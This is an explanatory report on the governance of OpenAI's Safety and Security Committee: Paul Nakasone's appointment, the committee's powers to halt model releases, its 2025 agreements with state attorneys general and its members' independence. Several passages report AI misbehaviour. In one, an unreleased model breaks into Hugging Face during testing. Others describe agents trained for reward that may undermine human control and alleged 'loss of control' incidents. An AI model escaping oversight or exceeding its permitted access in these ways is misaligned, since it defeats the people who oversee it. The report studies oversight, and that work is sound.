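# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the appointment of former NSA director Paul Nakasone

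## How the committee and the appointment came about, May to September 2024

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board of directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. It oversees safety and security in the development and release of the company's AI models. The board created it on 28 May 2024, the same month that OpenAI's chief scientist and its head of alignment research left. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined both the board and the committee on 13 June. Until February 2024 he had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, and US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks.

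### A nonprofit board over a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

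The board that set up the committee in 2024 belonged to a nonprofit that also governed a fast-growing business. In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a duty to advance a stated mission). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the committee remains with the nonprofit.

Most of OpenAI's directors in 2024 had joined after the previous board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. That board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as its chairman. Altman returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and OpenAI announced a new initial board of Bret Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Summers had been US Treasury secretary.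 D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only one of the three who had sat on the board that fired Altman, PBS reported at the time.

Taylor and Summers then oversaw an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI released, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. However, Goldman and Kahn (2024) wrote in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that the safety of OpenAI's work had clearly been a point of contention among board members and others focused on safety.

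On 8 March 2024 OpenAI added three directors and returned Altman to the board, bringing it to seven members (OpenAI, 2024). The new directors were Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had been general counsel of Sony and had earlier counselled President Clinton; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. It created new committees too, but named only one in March, for mission and strategy.

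### The departures of May 2024

Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, had stayed at the company after he left the board. Fortune (2024) described him as a key player in Altman's brief removal. On 14 May OpenAI (2024) announced that he was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, would succeed him. Sutskever made no public complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial".

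Jan Leike, who resigned the same week, did complain. He and Sutskever had led a research team called Superalignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want, and the team's task was to solve it before anyone built a system too capable to control. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team. Lawfare pointed out that this was a large promise for a company whose main expense is computing power.

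Leike's last day was 16 May, according to the Milwaukee Independent. On 17 May he explained why he had left in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He said his team had been "struggling for compute", the processing time it needed for its research. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Decoder's summary of the posts, he wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for and securing the next generations of models. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research groups.

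Four days later, at a government summit on AI safety in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) published a list of ten safety practices. The last one describes how the company made release decisions before the committee existed. A group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on what a model could do and made recommendations, company leadership made the final decision, and the board oversaw that decision. OpenAI also wrote that, as it moved towards its next large model, it would need more time for safety testing before major launches and security that could ultimately withstand "sophisticated state actor attacks", meaning intrusions by hackers who work for a government. It promised to share more in the coming weeks. OpenAI had therefore publicly named defence against foreign governments as a goal three weeks before it announced that a former head of the NSA would join the board.

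### The committee of 28 May

The first of those changes to appear was the committee. On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced that four directors would lead it: Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. Five members of staff would sit on it as well:

- Jakub Pachocki, the new chief scientist
- Matt Knight, who ran security
- Aleksander Madry, who ran preparedness (the work of testing models for dangerous capabilities)
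- John Schulman, who led the work on alignment science
- Lilian Weng, who was in charge of safety systems

The committee would make recommendations to the full board on "critical safety and security decisions" for OpenAI's projects and operations, but the board would make the decisions. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and further developing OpenAI's processes and safeguards, then report to the board. After the board had considered the report, OpenAI would publish an update on the recommendations it had adopted, in a manner "consistent with safety and security", which left room to withhold some information. In the same announcement, the company disclosed that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, its term for a model at the leading edge of capability.

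Superalignment, the team that OpenAI had just dissolved, was a group of researchers who worked on an unsolved technical problem and had a claim on a share of the company's computers. The new committee consisted of directors and senior managers who reviewed the company's procedures. It had no research programme, and its announcement did not restore the computing power that Leike said his team had lacked. Some of the press nevertheless described the committee as a replacement for Superalignment. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead a new team "with the same charge", which is not quite right.

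OpenAI also said it would retain and consult outside experts to support the committee, and it named two "former cybersecurity officials", Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising the company on security. He had retired from the NSA at the end of March 2024, two months before the announcement, after 34 years there. He had led its Tailored Access Operations unit, which breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. According to the NSA, he was later White House cybersecurity coordinator, from March 2017 to May 2018, and served for a time as acting homeland security adviser. The Record's *NSA Cybersecurity Director Rob Joyce to retire, agency says* reports that from 2021 he ran the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, which works with government and private firms to defend against intrusions. An undated biography, Aspen Security Forum's *Rob Joyce*, still lists the OpenAI committee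 among his current work, next to advisory positions with Microsoft and other firms. Carlin, a lawyer, had served under President Obama as head of the US Department of Justice's National Security Division, which prosecutes espionage and state-backed hacking.

Two weeks before Nakasone joined the board, then, the committee already had a recent NSA official to call on.

### The appointment of 13 June

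On 13 June, OpenAI (2024) announced that Nakasone had joined its board of directors and that, as a "first priority", he would join the Safety and Security Committee. The company tied the appointment to the need to protect the large supercomputers it uses to train its models, its "sensitive model weights", and the data customers entrust to it.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them, and together they are the model. OpenAI does not release them. It runs its models on servers it controls and lets customers send requests, so it can refuse some uses and cut off some users. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without those controls. Stolen customer data would expose what people and businesses had typed into the system, but it would not give the thief a model. An intruder in the training supercomputers might copy weights or interfere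 with a model while OpenAI was still training it.

OpenAI also hoped that Nakasone's insights would help it understand how AI can strengthen cybersecurity by detecting attacks and responding to them quickly. It mentioned hospitals, schools and financial institutions as frequent targets that might benefit. This hope concerned other organisations' defences rather than OpenAI's own, and the company attached no programme or date to it. The only specific duty in the announcement was the seat on the committee. Nakasone joined as a director, without an executive post, and Taylor said that his experience would "help guide" OpenAI in achieving its mission.

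Nakasone served for 37 years, much of that time in intelligence and cyber posts, and ran Army Cyber Command from October 2016. In 2018 President Trump picked him to lead both the NSA and US Cyber Command, and he kept both posts under President Biden until 2 February 2024. At Cyber Command he introduced "persistent engagement", a doctrine of constant contact with foreign hackers that includes offensive action against them. At the NSA, as The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA usher in Haugh as new chief* (2024) reported, he set up the Cybersecurity Directorate that Joyce later ran, and he oversaw the 2023 opening of a centre to help protect AI from hacking and theft of intellectual property. When OpenAI appointed him, he was also the founding director of a national defence institute at Vanderbilt University.

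The two organisations he led do different work. The NSA is the US government's agency for cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. It produces signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and other electronic signals, and passes what it learns to policymakers and the armed forces. It also protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information, and helps to defend military suppliers. US Cyber Command is part of the armed forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), it defends the Defense Department's information systems, supports commanders with operations in computer networks and defends the country against cyberattacks. One officer heads both organisations, an arrangement officials call "dual-hatted".

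Nakasone's career covered interception, attack and defence. In its profile of him, OpenAI did not mention signals intelligence and described his NSA role only as safeguarding the country's digital infrastructure and advancing its cyber defence capabilities.

The committee's 90-day review period ended on 26 August, and OpenAI published the results three weeks later in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The update also announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board with authority to delay releases. Nakasone stayed on the committee under a new chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Altman left it, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*.

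| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who returns within days under a new board |
| 2 February 2024 | Nakasone hands over the NSA and US Cyber Command |
| 8 March 2024 | Three new directors join the board and Altman rejoins it |
| 14 May 2024 | OpenAI announces Sutskever's departure |
| 17 May 2024 | Leike publishes his reasons for resigning; Bloomberg reports the end of the Superalignment team |
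| 21 May 2024 | OpenAI states that its security must come to withstand attacks by states |
| 28 May 2024 | The board forms the Safety and Security Committee |
| 13 June 2024 | Nakasone joins the board, with a place on the committee |
| 16 September 2024 | OpenAI publishes the results of the review and changes the committee's status and membership |

Observers have interpreted the appointment in three compatible ways. By OpenAI's account, it added security expertise, because Nakasone knows how states break into networks and how to keep them out, and would use that knowledge to protect the company's models and data. Others see it as a signal to Washington that officials could trust OpenAI, since two presidents had trusted the general it appointed. This is a variant of the view in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024) that the company was looking to convince sceptics. The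 harshest critics say the appointment tied OpenAI to the surveillance state. One of them, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, called it a "calculated betrayal", as Roytburg (2024) reported in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director on its board*.

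## What the committee has the power to do

When OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and the full board decided what to do with them. Since October 2025, under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, the committee can stop the release of a model.

Accounts of the committee tend to confuse four different powers. A body that *advises* gives an opinion, and someone else decides whether to follow it. A body with a right to be *briefed* receives information but may have no say in what happens next. If a body must *approve* an action, the action cannot go ahead without its consent. If the committee can only *halt* a model's release, the release goes ahead when the committee does nothing, perhaps because it has not met or cannot agree.

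| Power | From 28 May 2024 | From 16 September 2024 | From October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Yes, to the full board | Yes | Yes |
| Be briefed | No stated right | Yes, by company leadership on major releases | Yes, and the chair also receives what the for-profit's board receives |
| Approve | No | A planned safety framework | An "effective approval right" over the for-profit's safety and security actions |
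| Halt | No | May delay a release, "along with the full board" | May halt a release, even one that risk thresholds permit |

### The powers of September 2024

In its post of 16 September 2024, OpenAI turned the committee from a temporary review group into a standing oversight committee of the board. Company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations of each major model. It would also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models and on the results of monitoring after release.

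OpenAI also wrote in the post that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The wording leaves open whether the committee could order a delay alone or needed the other directors, and OpenAI did not specify who would judge whether the concerns had been addressed.

The post required the committee to approve only OpenAI's planned "integrated safety and security framework," which would define the criteria for launching a model. That power lets the committee set the criteria, but managers still apply them to each model.

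The committee's legal authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors adopted a day earlier, on 15 September, by unanimous written consent, meaning that every director agreed in writing instead of voting at a meeting. The resolution, quoted in part in the agreement with California, gives the committee the task of "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, in both the development and the deployment of models.

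### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring put these powers at risk because OpenAI Group PBC was to be a separate corporation with its own directors. A committee of one corporation's board cannot ordinarily give orders to another corporation's managers, so a committee that stayed with the nonprofit could have lost its authority over the people who build and release the models.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, were both reviewing the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, covers the committee in paragraphs 8 to 11.

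Under paragraph 9, the committee stays with the nonprofit and keeps the powers set out in the September 2024 resolution. The nonprofit and the new for-profit corporation must sign a contract that extends those powers to the corporation. The contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, in line with the practice before the restructuring. The word "effective" could mean that the company needs the committee's consent before each major release, or only that the committee can stop a release by objecting.

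The contract itself would presumably settle that. OpenAI must promptly give the contract and any material amendment to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them. The memorandum also does not reproduce the contract's terms, so it does not show whether the committee's silence counts as consent, how quickly the company must comply with an order or what happens if it refuses.

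Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. In paragraph 8, OpenAI agreed to remove that balancing for safety and security issues. On those issues, the for-profit's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission and forbids them to weigh the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The rule also covers decisions that committee members make in that role.

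This rule matters most when a decision is expensive. It gives directors who vote to comply with a costly halt a defence against stockholders who complain about lost revenue. Directors who oppose the halt cannot cite that revenue as a reason. However, the rule limits the reasons directors may give more than the conclusions they may reach. A director could still argue in good faith that delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor get ahead.

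Under paragraph 11, the committee may require "mitigation measures", "up to and including" a halt to a model's release. It can do this even for a model that OpenAI could release under its own risk thresholds. The committee therefore does not have to show that a model failed one of OpenAI's tests.

Paragraph 10 lets the committee's chair attend all meetings of the for-profit's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything regularly shared with those directors, plus anything else shared with them about AI safety and security.

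OpenAI and California described the power to halt as one the committee "has and will continue to have". That is stronger than the September 2024 post, which gave the committee authority to delay "along with the full board", though the resolution behind the post may have gone further. The larger change in 2025 was that California could also hold OpenAI to the arrangement, which had previously been only the company's own public commitment.

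Delaware obtained similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists those that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured as a condition of not objecting to the recapitalization. The committee stays with the nonprofit and can halt a release even if the thresholds would permit it. On safety and security issues, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission. The announcement calls the committee "a critical decision maker" but does not mention the contract or an approval right.

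Delaware is also to receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance generally, while California is to receive it for any material change to the committee's authority. Paragraph 11 sets no minimum notice period for changes to that authority, although OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice of other events, such as a change of control of the for-profit. Notice is weaker than consent, but removing the halting power would be hard to reconcile with the promise that the committee "will continue to have" it.

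### How a release decision reaches the committee

The thresholds the committee can override are, in practice, those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capability, for example, if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

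This version of the framework dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI has announced that it will replace it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It confirmed that rating under the existing framework on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was still using the Critical level on 5 November, when it gave another model that rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

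Under the April 2025 rules, a decision on a new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it makes a recommendation.
3. OpenAI Leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release the model and what remaining risk to accept.
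4. The committee has "visibility into processes", can review the decision and can require reports and information from leadership.

Leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair for one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group's participation, so the group only advises. Everyone in the first three steps ultimately answers to the chief executive, and the committee is the first body in the sequence that does not.

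The framework gives the committee less authority than OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General does. Under the framework, the board, not the committee, "may reverse a decision" or impose a different course. The memorandum is the better guide to what the committee may order, because it came later and OpenAI cannot change it alone. The framework shows that a case would reach the committee last, after leadership has decided.

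Control of the safety framework also matters because the framework defines what counts as dangerous. In September 2024 OpenAI promised that the committee would approve its new framework. But under the April 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them in the usual way. OpenAI also has a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. It presents material updates of that document to the committee "for oversight", and also to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes. Neither document requires the committee's approval, though the committee may well have been asked to give it.

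The committee's power to halt a release partly makes up for this. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, subject to conditions that include a public acknowledgement. If leadership used that provision to permit a release, the committee could still stop it. The committee could also act on risks that the framework does not measure, because the memorandum covers "safety and security issues" without limiting them to the framework's three categories or its scale of harm.

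### A worked case: doubts about the weights

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model. It stays below High in all three categories, the Safety Advisory Group recommends no further action, and the chief executive approves the launch. But outside security testers have found that a few engineers can copy the model's weights without anyone else's approval. The committee learns of this and doubts that the weights are secure.

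The model's test results do not resolve that doubt. The framework sets thresholds for what a model can do and prescribes security controls for models that reach High. OpenAI also designs its tests around the access it expects people to have. For example, the framework lists fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour, as something to test if OpenAI plans to release the weights. A thief could fine-tune stolen weights regardless of OpenAI's plans, so a model that tested below High might become more dangerous if stolen.

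The committee's scheduled briefing covers safety evaluations, in which this model did well. Under the framework, reports on security controls go to leadership. The committee would therefore learn of the testers' finding only if managers passed it on, if security staff raised it in their regular contacts with the committee, or if it reached the for-profit's board and, through it, the committee's chair. Once the committee suspects a problem, it can demand the full report. A former head of the NSA should know which reports to ask for, which could make a real difference.

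An order from the committee to halt the release would only partly help. The weights sit on OpenAI's servers whether or not customers can use the model, so a thief can copy them even if the model is unreleased. A launch adds risk if the company has to run copies on more machines. It would be more useful for the committee to order a mitigation measure, such as requiring a second person's approval for any copy and a new outside test, and to hold the launch until both are in place. Paragraph 11 covers that entire order, even though the model passed.

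An order from the committee binds OpenAI Group PBC through its contract with the nonprofit. To comply, the chief executive would have to reverse his own approval. The for-profit's directors could dispute the committee's view of the risk if the matter went to them, but they could not object that a delay would cost too much.

The nonprofit's full board created the committee, gave it its powers by resolution, and could try to change them. If the change was material, the board would first have to warn the California attorney general, who could argue that taking away the committee's power broke the agreement.

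The nonprofit is the obvious candidate to enforce the order, because it is a party to the contract. It can also act without going to court, since it appoints the for-profit's directors and can remove them. Either step depends on the nonprofit's board being willing to act against the company, and many of the same people sit on both boards.

If the nonprofit did nothing, the California attorney general could go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which hears disputes under the memorandum. He would probably have to argue that a committee whose orders the company ignores lacks the authority OpenAI promised. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The memorandum applies only to its two parties, so employees, customers and the public cannot bring claims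 under it.

An attorney general would also have to find out that the company had resisted an order from the committee. The memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to report either the order or the resistance. Senior managers of the for-profit must be available to meet California's officials quarterly, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year, but the memorandum provides for no such meetings with the Safety and Security Committee. The state would therefore probably depend on a committee member or an employee to come forward.

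California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegations that ITPro quotes concern the company's models and culture, not a refusal to obey the committee.

### Training and internal use

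A model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a halt on release would not have stopped it. Whether the committee can intervene before release is therefore at least as important as its power over launches, but the published terms are much less clear about it.

The argument that the committee has broad power rests on paragraph 9. The committee oversees safety and security practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right covers the for-profit's actions in that area. Any ordinary reading of "development" includes training. If the committee must approve how OpenAI secures a training run, it can presumably refuse, and OpenAI would have to change or stop the run if it respected the refusal.

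Paragraph 11 suggests a narrower power. The strongest measure it names is halting a *release*, and the phrase "up to and including" seems to make that the limit. A lawyer for the company could argue that stopping a training run is more drastic than stopping a launch, and so goes beyond what OpenAI agreed to. OpenAI's earlier descriptions also focused on launches. Its February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments described the committee's work as oversight of "major model releases" (OpenAI, 2025).

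The wider reading seems to me to fit the wording better, since "mitigation measures" is a general term and the committee's remit explicitly includes development. But the wording includes no explicit power to halt training, and the contract may or may not supply one.

OpenAI's own rules do apply during training. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified them. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before the company uses it internally on a large scale. Leadership applies these rules, though, and the committee's role is again to review the decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might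 get around the company's oversight.

OpenAI began to extend its checks on training after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If OpenAI sent these documents to the committee, it would have something definite to examine before a run continued.

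OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, comes closest to describing the committee's powers. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI says the committee oversees all three stages, but it writes only that its own determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Under that wording, a model could go from training into daily use by OpenAI's staff without the committee looking at it, unless the committee asked to.

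## How independent the committee is

The committee can stop a release, but it will only do so if its members are free to act against the company's wishes and know when they should. That takes four kinds of independence:

- From management: members do not work for the people they oversee.
- From the for-profit's board: members do not also help to run the business they may have to restrain.
- From financial interest: members do not gain or lose money by their decisions.
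- In information: members can find out what is happening without relying on the people they oversee.

Since September 2024, no member of the committee has worked for OpenAI's management. But most members also sit on the for-profit's board, little is public about their financial interests, and the committee has no known staff of its own.

### Management

Six of the nine people on the first committee, Altman and five members of his staff, worked for OpenAI. The obvious objection was that the company was policing itself. The heads of security and preparedness were helping to review their own departments. Altman led the management that decided on releases, and he was also helping to advise the board on how to oversee that management.

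The committee's first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes, and one reason to include staff was that the people who ran those processes knew most about them. That reason is good enough for a temporary working group, but much weaker for a body that may have to overrule management.

Two outsiders joined before the review ended, Nakasone in June 2024 and Zico Kolter on 8 August. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how well AI models withstand attacks. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment, it cited his team's 2023 work on automated ways to bypass language models' safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's "technical experts" were still on the committee when Kolter joined.

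They and Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, left the committee in the reorganisation of 16 September 2024. Kolter became its chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. It seemed to Morris that OpenAI had removed Altman to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

Altman still has some indirect influence. He sits on the Foundation's board, which created the committee and can change it, and he was a director when the board appointed Nakasone, Kolter and the newest member, Paul Christiano. The Foundation could also apparently put him back on the committee without breaking the 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, unless the unpublished resolution of September 2024 forbids it. The memorandum requires the for-profit's audit, compensation and nominating committees to consist solely of independent directors, but on the Safety and Security Committee it restricts only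 the chair, who may not sit on the for-profit's board.

### The for-profit's board

According to OpenAI's structure page, every director the Foundation had at the restructuring, other than Kolter, also joined the board of OpenAI Group, so Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman sit on both boards. Kolter attends Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI says the overlap is partly meant to avoid "fragmented governance".

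| Committee member | Joined | Left | Role on OpenAI Group's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | May 2024 | – | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | May 2024 | – | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | – | Director |
| Zico Kolter (chair) | August 2024 | – | Observer without a vote |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | – | Observer without a vote |
| Sam Altman | May 2024 | September 2024 | Director |
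| Bret Taylor | May 2024 | September 2024 | Chair |
| Five members of staff | May 2024 | September 2024 | None |

As a director of Group, Nakasone helps set business plans that he may have to disrupt as a committee member. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues reduces this conflict, because he has the same duty on those issues whichever board he is acting for. The conflict remains when directors have to decide whether something is a safety issue, and in other areas where the business and the mission may conflict. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives lobbying as an example. The group, a coalition of former OpenAI employees and public-interest lawyers, campaigned against the restructuring.

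California's memorandum requires directors who sit on both the charity's and the for-profit's boards to take annual training in their duties to each organization. The for-profit's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so an officer of the company helps teach directors when to put the charity first.

The overlap also weakens the Foundation's strongest general power, to appoint and remove Group's directors, because most of the people who would have to discipline Group's board are members of it. *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise the coalition's letters, argued that near-identical boards significantly undermine this power.

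Not For Private Gain explained that shareholders of OpenAI Group can remove its directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. This power does not extend to the committee. If Nakasone supported an expensive halt, shareholders could in principle vote him off Group's board, but he would keep his seat on the Foundation's board and therefore his place on the committee.

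### The second director

Both attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap. California's memorandum says that within a year of the restructuring, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the committee's chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. The Delaware Department of Justice left out "current" and requires that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair, not serve on Group's board, so OpenAI could comply by appointing somebody new. OpenAI's page said a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which suggests that someone already on both boards would give up a seat.

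In the first ten months after the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, OpenAI did not name a second director to sit only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Instead, the Foundation announced in July 2026 that David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial company BNY, were joining both its own board and the for-profit company's.

On 9 September, Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee. The Foundation said he would be a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board, like Kolter. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* says he joined both boards as a director, but the Foundation's own account is more authoritative.

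Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the rule. Whether it satisfies California's depends on what "current" means. If it means people who were directors when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025, he does not count, and one of the original directors would have had to leave Group's board by 28 October 2026. If it means anyone on the nonprofit's board by that date, he does count. The Foundation connected his appointment to its commitments to the two attorneys general, but did not say that he filled this place. Even the critics did not insist on the strict reading. In 2025 Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to bring in a new director with relevant expertise, and cited this rule as the occasion to do so.

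The Foundation's board grew to eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on Group's board. If one of the original directors had instead left Group's board, with no other changes, six of the Foundation's eight directors would have sat on both. The share of members without a seat on Group's board rose more on the committee, from one in four to two in five.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined the board, he was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced AI models.

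Christiano openly criticized the AI industry on the day he joined OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" of AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and described these figures as subjective beliefs. He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

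He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress very sharply, perhaps within months or a few years. The second was that developers train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to undermine human control. He thought recent incidents showed that this risk was more than theoretical.

Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also found it encouraging that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the risks seriously. His warning was unusually direct for an incoming director, and a board that wanted a compliant committee would probably have picked someone else. By his own standard, though,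 a frank statement is weaker evidence than what the committee does afterward.

His government post creates a separate conflict, because the office he advises evaluates models from OpenAI and its competitors. The Foundation said that as a government adviser he would recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals restrict only his government work, so he can take full part in the committee's decisions. The government loses his help with evaluations, which had been his work there.

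### Financial interest

Not For Private Gain (2026) found clear commercial ties to OpenAI for six of the ten directors who served just before Christiano joined. Of those six, only D'Angelo sits on the committee. He runs Quora, whose Poe service gives users access to various AI models and is, according to the coalition, a major OpenAI customer. His vote on whether to delay a model may therefore affect when his own company can offer it.

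The other five are Altman, Taylor, Vélez, Vince and Adebayo Ogunlesi, a financier whose firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Nubank and BNY are OpenAI customers. Altman holds no shares in OpenAI but has stakes in about 400 other companies, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Some of them are OpenAI's suppliers or partners.

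Nakasone is not among the six. Inside Philanthropy lists only one outside post for him, at Vanderbilt University's national defence institute, and that job gives him no evident financial reason to want a model released sooner. Seligman's listed posts outside OpenAI are with two charities.

The case of Kolter, the committee's chair, is less clear. When he joined in 2024, he was also chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. AI developers are natural customers for such a firm, so he could have a business interest in staying on good terms with them. The coalition did not count this as a commercial tie.

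Pay and shareholdings are harder to assess because neither OpenAI's structure page nor Inside Philanthropy's profiles give directors' fees or state whether Nakasone or the other committee members own shares in Group. The Foundation did not disclose whether Christiano kept any equity from his years as an employee. OpenAI describes all the directors on its structure page except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. California's memorandum defines an independent director of Group as one with no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment, but lets Group's board decide who qualifies.

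A stock-market listing would probably make some of this public, because US rules require listed companies to disclose their directors' pay and shareholdings. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public.

Even a member who owns no shares serves the Foundation, a charity whose wealth is almost entirely a stake in OpenAI. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent of Group, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed and might bias the committee's decisions on releases.

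The mission-only rule is supposed to prevent that, since it also covers the Foundation's interests as a stockholder. But the Foundation spends its money on its mission, so a director could persuade himself that a higher share price also serves the mission. The stake gives directors a reason to be cautious too, since a serious accident could destroy much of its value.

### Information

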